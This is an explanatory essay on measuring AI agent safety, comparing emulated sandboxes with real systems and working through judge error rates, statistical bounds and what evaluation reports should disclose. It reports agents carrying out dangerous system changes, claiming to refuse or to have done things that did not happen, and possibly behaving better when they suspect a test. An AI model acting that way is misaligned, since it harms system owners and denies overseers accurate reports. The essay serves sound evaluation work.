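The 100 real runs take more work than their number suggests, because each one has to start from the same state, leave evidence of what happened and be cleaned up afterwards. In *LITMUS*, for example, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a real Ubuntu Linux system with 819 dangerous requests. These were 117 basic requests, such as stopping a security service or adding a login key to a protected file, and six disguised versions of each. The researchers first tried every basic request on a live machine and revised or dropped those that did not work.

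Six agents take part in each test. One restores the machine to a known starting state. Another plays the user, delivering the request and answering questions such as "are you sure?". The target agent then acts on the machine. Another agent runs inspection commands, for instance to check whether the firewall is still on, and saves the results. One judge uses these records to decide whether the dangerous change took place, while a second judge reads only the conversation. The first agent then undoes the changes. The researchers ran each case three times, and the overall rates of dangerous actions varied between repetitions with a standard deviation of 1.3 to 4.7 percentage points.

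The two judges disagreed in 8% to 10% of the basic cases, depending on the model. In 4.6% to 6.0%, the target reported doing something that had not happened. In 2.9% to 4.8%, it refused in words although the dangerous change had gone through. A judge who reads only the transcript would count these refusals as safe. An emulated sandbox has no machine to inspect, so it cannot reveal such mismatches unless a program stores the state.

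People checked 351 of the cases by hand. The inspection commands had failed in 1.42% of them and the restoration commands in 2.85%. Failed restorations are especially worrying because a volume deleted in one run may still be missing when the next begins. In the disk-space test, the evaluator can avoid this by discarding the virtual machine after each run and starting from a saved image, provided that the virtual machine contains every system the target can change.

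The judge of the machine's state was wrong in 1.99% of cases. That error rate is low, but it would produce about two wrong labels in 100 paired scenarios, and the correction in the example depends on a difference of four. The evaluator should therefore read every pair in which the emulated and real outcomes differ, and a sample of the others.

A tester also has to use the agent software that people will run. When Zhang and colleagues moved the same six models from OpenClaw, a widely used agent program, to another called Hermes Agent, the rate of dangerous actions shifted by an average of 12 percentage points per model. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped from 58% to 34%, while Qwen3.6-plus rose from 56% to 76%. Testing on a real operating system with the wrong agent program can therefore produce a larger error than the four-point one that the correction was meant to fix.

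Even on a real machine, evaluators find only the effects they check for. LITMUS bases its inspection commands on success and failure patterns that the researchers wrote for each case, which works well when the request names the harm. The request in the disk-space test doesn't mention payroll, so the evaluator also has to compare the machine's whole state before and after and let the nightly jobs run.

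## What a clean result supports

Many evaluators have no real system to compare with and must decide how far to trust an agent from a batch of emulated runs in which the judge flagged nothing. A clean batch is reassuring only if a dangerous action during the test would probably have led to a flag. Evaluators usually check an emulated test by reading the flagged runs, which doesn't measure how often dangerous actions go unflagged.

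### False alarms and misses

A false alarm occurs when the judge flags a run in which the agent did nothing that would cause harm on a real system. A miss occurs when a run passes even though the agent did something that would cause such harm. Reviewers can find false alarms by reading the flagged runs, but misses are in runs that nobody flagged, and the transcript often contains no sign of them.

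According to Li and colleagues, human reviewers confirmed that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified were real risks. This figure reflects ToolEmu's false alarms but not the dangerous errors it missed. If 69 of 100 identified failures were genuine, the figure would be the same whether the agents had made 69 dangerous errors in those tests or 690.

Li and colleagues call the 31.2% of flagged runs that contained no real error a false positive rate, but that term normally means the share of harmless runs that a test flags. If 200 of 1,000 runs contain real errors and the judge flags 100 runs, 69 of them correctly, then it wrongly flags 31 of the 800 harmless runs, which is a false positive rate of about 3.9%.

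| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flags that are correct | 69 of 100 flagged runs | 69% |
| False positive rate | 31 of 800 harmless runs | 3.9% |
| Detection rate | 69 of 200 real errors | 34.5% |

Reviewers can calculate the 69% figure by reading only the flagged runs. To calculate the detection rate, they need to know the real errors from another source, such as documented incidents or runs on a real system.

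Li and colleagues also argue that less realistic environments make agents look safer. They contrast ToolEmu's 23.9% with the results of *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025), which used real tools and found that agents behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of tasks even when the request was harmless. Their claim is plausible, but this comparison is weak evidence for it. The tasks and models differ, 23.9% is the figure for the safest agent, and *OpenAgentSafety* counts only runs in which the agent reached a point where it could act unsafely. Counting every task lowers its overall unsafe rates from 49–73% to 30–41%.

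### What the judge overlooks

OpenAgentSafety tested agents with real tools, so it shows how many errors a judge misses when no emulator is involved. GPT-4.1 read each agent's reasoning and actions and classified the run as unsafe, safe, or over before the agent reached the danger. Two people also labelled 100 randomly sampled GPT-4o runs and agreed with each other 94% of the time.

| Label | People | GPT-4.1 |
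|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 71.7% | 35.9% |
| Safe | 7.6% | 21.7% |
| Never reached the danger | 20.7% | 42.4% |

The judge flagged half as many unsafe runs as the people did, so its detection rate was at most 50%, and lower if any of its flags were wrong. It often missed unsafe behaviour that the agent implied but did not state. For example, an agent might call the tools that carry out a harmful request without ever agreeing to it in words. The judge also treated login errors and failed tool calls as proof that the agent had got stuck, although the agent went on to act unsafely.

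A smaller model that other researchers had trained to judge agent safety labelled 81.5% of the runs unsafe, so it raised more false alarms. All these models are old, and current judges are probably better. Evaluators still have to check their own judge against human labels, since it may flag safe runs or miss unsafe ones.

A program that inspects the final state catches some damage that a judge misses. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that for Claude Sonnet 4, in 15% of the runs that reached the danger, the judge called the run safe although the program found actual damage. Many of these cases involved security settings or credentials. But the program misses attempts that failed. For o3-mini, it flagged 32% of the runs, while the judge flagged 73%.

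A judge can also notice a problem but have no suitable category to score it under. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their company's agent, which takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automated pass-or-fail check flagged none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In a larger set of 220, the judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. But it could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of 114 notes about order confirmations or the shopping cart under brand voice. The pass-or-fail check didn't use these scores, and failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule.

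Before trusting a count of zero failures, an evaluator can run a few transcripts she knows are bad through the whole process, from the judge to the final count, and check that they are counted as failures. She should also read a sample of the judge's written notes on runs that passed.

When the judge flags at least some runs, she can correct the measured rate for its errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. If *p* is the share of runs the judge flags, *q₁* its detection rate and *q₀* the share of harmless runs it passes, the corrected unsafe rate is

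*(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)*.

Suppose the judge flags 5% of runs, detects 80% of errors and passes 97% of harmless runs. The corrected error rate is then 0.02 / 0.77, or 2.6%. If the judge never raises a false alarm, the corrected rate is the share of runs it flags, *p*, divided by its detection rate.

The correction is unreliable when the judge is weak or the result is clean. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. If the judge has a detection rate of 50% and passes 90% of harmless runs, the denominator is 0.4, so an error of one percentage point in *p* moves the estimate by 2.5 points. If the judge flags nothing, the formula returns zero or a negative number, however many errors the judge misses. The evaluator should therefore correct the upper bound on the rate instead of the rate itself.

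### From zero failures to an upper bound

If an agent completes *n* independent runs without a flag, the 95% upper bound on the share of its runs that the test would flag is roughly *3/n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the test would flag a share *p* of runs, the chance of *n* runs without a flag is *(1 − p)ⁿ*, and the bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. No flags in 300 runs gives a bound of about 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to AI safety tests and gives a bound of 0.57% for 520 clean prompts.

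This is a bound on flags, not on errors. For an error to lead to a flag, the emulator has to reproduce its harmful result and the judge has to recognise it. Let *e* be the share of runs in which the target makes a dangerous error, *c* the share of those errors that the emulator reproduces, and *d* the judge's detection rate. The test then flags *e · c · d* of the runs, and a clean batch shows that

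*e ≤ 3 / (n · c · d)*.

The table applies this to 300 clean runs. The 65% is the emulator's score in the example with planted incidents, and the 50% is the lower end of its interval. The 20% represents an emulator that hides 80% of the target's errors because the two have the same gaps.

| Errors the emulator reproduces | Errors the judge detects | Upper bound on the target's error rate | Clean runs needed for a 1% bound |
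|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1.0% | 300 |
| 65% | 80% | 1.9% | about 580 |
| 50% | 80% | 2.5% | 750 |
| 65% | 50% | 3.1% | about 920 |
| 20% | 80% | 6.3% | about 1,900 |
| 0% | any | none | no number is enough |

The last row covers the case where the emulator never writes the payroll job. In that case, the target could pass 300,000 emulated runs and still delete the archive every time on the real server.

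An average score can hide harms that the emulator never reproduces. If an emulator with a score of 65% reproduces each harm about two times in three, the bound of 1.9% holds. But it might instead always reproduce 65% of the harms and never the other 35%. A target that is careful about the first group and always errs on the second would then have a clean record despite an error rate of 35%. Replaying the missed incidents distinguishes the two cases. The evaluator should label as untested any harms that never appear, and exclude them from the bound.

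The number of runs also needs care, for three reasons.

Some runs end before the target reaches the dangerous situation. The judge in OpenAgentSafety estimated that this happened in 35% to 49% of tasks, though its estimates were too high. If 120 of the 300 disk-space runs ended before the target could delete anything, only the other 180 count, and the basic bound rises from 1% to 1.7%.

Repeated runs of the same scenario tend to have the same outcome, so they provide less information than the same number of different scenarios. Kaur applies a standard correction, dividing the number of runs by *1 + (m − 1)ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between them. Thirty scenarios with ten runs each and a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to about 158 independent runs, and the bound nearly doubles to 1.9%. With a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to about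 55, and the bound is 5.5%. Kaur notes that this is an approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly for a published figure.

When an auditor adapts to the target's answers, each audit counts as only one trial, because its 30 turns depend on one another, as do the branches the auditor creates by rolling back. An evaluator who counts every turn and branch as a separate trial will report an upper bound on the failure rate that is far too low.

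The bound applies only to the kinds of scenario in the test. Kaur points out that without an assumption linking the test to real use, a clean result puts no limit on the real failure rate. For example, if every emulated operator writes in English, the target could still fail every time an operator writes in Spanish.

### How far a clean result should change a belief

A bound ignores what the evaluator believed beforehand, which Bayes' rule takes into account. Suppose that experience with similar agents suggests a 20% chance that the target is unsafe, meaning that it errs too often for the company to use it. She runs a batch of tests and the judge flags nothing. If *u* is the share of unsafe agents that would pass such a batch and *s* the share of safe agents that would, the chance that this one is unsafe falls to

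*0.2u / (0.2u + 0.8s)*.

If safe agents always pass and unsafe agents pass 10% of the time, the probability that an agent with a clean batch is unsafe is 0.02 / 0.82, or 2.4%. If unsafe agents pass 70% of the time, it is 0.14 / 0.94, or 15%, only slightly below the 20% assumed before testing. The table adds a case in which false alarms make one in ten safe agents fail.

| Unsafe agents that pass | Safe agents that pass | Chance of being unsafe after a clean batch | Chance of being unsafe after a flag |
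|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 2.4% | 100% |
| 70% | 100% | 15% | 100% |
| 10% | 90% | 2.7% | 69% |
| 70% | 90% | 16% | 43% |

When the judge flags nothing, the main concern is failures it missed. False alarms matter a great deal once it has flagged something, but they barely affect the meaning of a clean batch. A high share of confirmed flags, such as ToolEmu's, cannot support a clean result because it measures how often flags are correct, not how many failures the judge misses.

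The chance that an unsafe agent passes depends partly on the bound's inputs. Suppose an unsafe agent errs in 1% of runs. If every error were flagged, it would pass 300 runs 5% of the time, and a clean batch would lower the evaluator's estimate of the chance that the agent is unsafe from 20% to 1.2%. If the emulator reproduced 65% of errors and the judge detected 80% of those, the agent would pass 21% of the time, and a clean batch would lower the estimate to 5%. If the emulator reproduced only 20% of errors and the judge stayed the same, the agent would pass 62% of the time, and the estimate would fall to 13%.

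A second clean batch is weaker evidence than the first if both use the same emulator. If unsafe agents passed 70% of the time by chance alone, a second clean batch would lower the probability that the agent is unsafe from 15% to 11%. But if they pass because the emulator never creates the conditions that trigger their error, they will pass every later batch, and the probability will stay at 15%.

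The evaluator can measure the pass rate with what Kaur calls a positive control, a reference model known to have the fault. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. For the disk-space test, the controls could be 20 combinations of models and prompts that have already caused harm on a disposable server. If two pass in the emulator, the estimated pass rate is 10%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 30%. If the true rate is 30%, a clean batch would leave a 7% chance that the target is unsafe.

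Even a well-measured pass rate for unsafe control models may underestimate how often an unsafe target would pass. A control that misbehaves openly is easier to catch than an agent that recognises the test and behaves better during it. The emulator may also share more gaps with the target than with the older models used as controls, and so miss more of the target's failures.

### Failures too rare to sample

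Some failures are so harmful that even a tiny rate matters. Williams and colleagues say that a simulation of 1 million conversations is unlikely to contain a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. About nine in ten such simulations would not contain one. For a 95% chance of at least one case, a developer would have to simulate 30 million conversations. If the emulator reproduced 65% of the failures and the judge detected 80% of those, a 95% chance of a flag would take about 58 million.

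A failure can also go unrecognised in the sample, particularly if it is of a new kind. Before they looked at the real conversations with GPT-5.4, the OpenAI researchers predicted that these would contain no new type of misbehaviour at a rate of about 0.003% or more. Their sample had about 700,000 replies, for which the rule of three would give a limit of 0.0004%. Their limit was higher because they relied on an automated search to find a new type only if it had at least ten cases, and they allowed for up to ten new types. To keep the total chance of a miss below 5%, each type could have at most a 0.5% chance of producing fewer than ten cases. That requires an expected 20 cases, or one in 35,000 replies.

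The search found no new type, but the conclusion assumes that ten cases are enough. The evidence for that assumption is one success in hindsight, with calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations in which a failure is likely, then reweighting the results to correct for this. The disk-space test already does something similar, because every scenario contains a hazard. If one real cleanup in 200 has a hidden dependency, an upper bound of 1.9% on the failure rate in the scenarios becomes about one in 10,000 for all cleanups. Getting the same bound from randomly chosen cleanups would take 60,000 clean runs instead of 300. The gain depends on the one-in-200 figure being right, and it covers only hazards that someone put into the scenarios. The researchers add that a model with new abilities or tools may cause harm in ways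 that old conversations never reveal, and reweighting cannot correct for that.

Beyond a certain point, more testing is impractical. If an agent fails on average once in 100,000 runs, a batch of 100,000 will still show no failures 37% of the time. For dangers this rare, Kaur recommends that developers state that further testing is impractical and rely on other evidence. For an agent with access to storage volumes, engineers could directly test a permission system that blocks unapproved deletions.

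### Why a weak test can still be worth running

People who use emulators can fairly reply that this arithmetic applies only to clean results. If the target deletes an archive in an emulated run without checking what depends on it, the evaluator has learned something, even if the emulator leaves out many other dangers. Once a rerun on a disposable server confirms the harm, the emulator's faults no longer matter for that finding.

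A single failure is much better evidence about what an agent can do than about how often it does it. Suppose an agent fails once in 520 runs, and its true failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%. We would expect about five failures at 1% and two or three at 0.5%, so by Kaur's formula exactly one failure is about seven times more probable at the lower rate. One reproduced failure is nearly conclusive evidence that the agent can fail this way, while a clean result provides little evidence about whether it can.

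ToolEmu's 68.8% is useful to an evaluator who is looking for problems. If about two in three flagged failures are real, they are worth a reviewer's time, and a false alarm takes only as long as it takes to dismiss. The evaluator can therefore accept many false alarms and make the emulator as adversarial as she likes, provided that she checks each failure before reporting it.

A clean result is also good evidence against frequent errors of the kinds the emulator stages. An agent that errs in 10% of runs would complete 300 runs without a flag less than 1% of the time, even if only 16% of its errors led to a flag. This supports Kaur's main argument that tests of modest size can reveal a lot about common failures and almost nothing about rare ones.

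A clean result is weaker evidence when developers have used the same emulator to find and fix the agent's failures. For example, if an agent errs in 20 kinds of situation and the emulator can reproduce 13 of them, developers who fix all 13 will get a clean result on the next run, even though the other seven errors remain. The more thoroughly a team has used an emulator to repair an agent, the less a later clean result from that emulator means. The final check needs scenarios that the developers have not seen and, if possible, a different emulator or a real system.

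### What a report should disclose

Readers can judge what a clean result supports only if the report gives the necessary numbers. Kaur reviewed nine reports that AI developers published between 2023 and 2025 and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful cases and trials. None of the reports described how far the trials depended on one another. In Anthropic's report on Claude 2, for instance, four of 328 prompts led to a harmful response, but the model answered each prompt five times. The report doesn't give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640, so readers can't calculate the rate per answer, which is what users would experience.

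Li and colleagues propose a minimum standard for agent benchmarks that includes the agent's level of authority, the type of environment, confidence intervals and an audit of the judge. They also ask for the rate at which the agent refuses harmless tasks. An agent that refuses everything would also get a clean result, and 24 of the 40 benchmarks they reviewed measure only safety. Kaur's template adds the number of independent trials and the result of a positive control. Neither list includes how often an emulator reproduces a known harm, so a report on an emulated test needs a few more entries. The figures below are invented for the disk-space test.

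| What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|
| Target, agent software and permissions | Exact versions; may list and delete volumes without approval |
| Models used as emulator and judge, with their instructions | Versions and full prompts; both from a different developer than the target |
| What produced each type of reply | Real code for file searches, emulator for deletions and messages |
| Scenarios, runs and runs that reached the danger | 30 scenarios, 10 runs each; 240 of 300 runs reached a deletion |
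| Hazards covered, and known hazards left out | Payroll and backups covered; shared databases not covered |
| Known harms that the emulator reproduced | 26 of 40 incidents, with the dates and the emulator's training cut-off |
| Judge's errors against human labels | Detected 40 of 50 unsafe runs; flagged 2 of 100 harmless ones |
| Result of a positive control | 18 of 20 known-unsafe agents failed the test |
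| Signs that the target suspected a test | Share of runs, how the evaluator counted them, and whether she excluded any |
| Success on harmless versions of the tasks | 93% completed without a refusal |
| All flags, including dismissed ones | 6 flags, all dismissed, with the reason for each |
| Changes made after earlier rounds of testing | 4 failures fixed; 10 of the 30 scenarios are new since then |
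| Resulting bound and its assumptions | Errors in at most about 6% of runs with a listed hazard |

The last entry follows from the others. Only 240 runs count, so the basic bound is 3/240, or 1.25%. Because 40 incidents and 50 unsafe runs are small samples, the evaluator should divide this by the lower ends of the 95% intervals for the emulator and the judge, about 50% and 67%, which gives 3.7%. With eight counted runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.1, the result rises by a factor of 1.7 to about 6%. The three estimates have 5%, 2.5% and 2.5% probabilities of being wrong by chance, so the confidence in the final figure is about 90% instead of 95%. That figure also assumes that the emulator's omissions are unrelated to the target's errors, and the report should say whether anyone has checked this.
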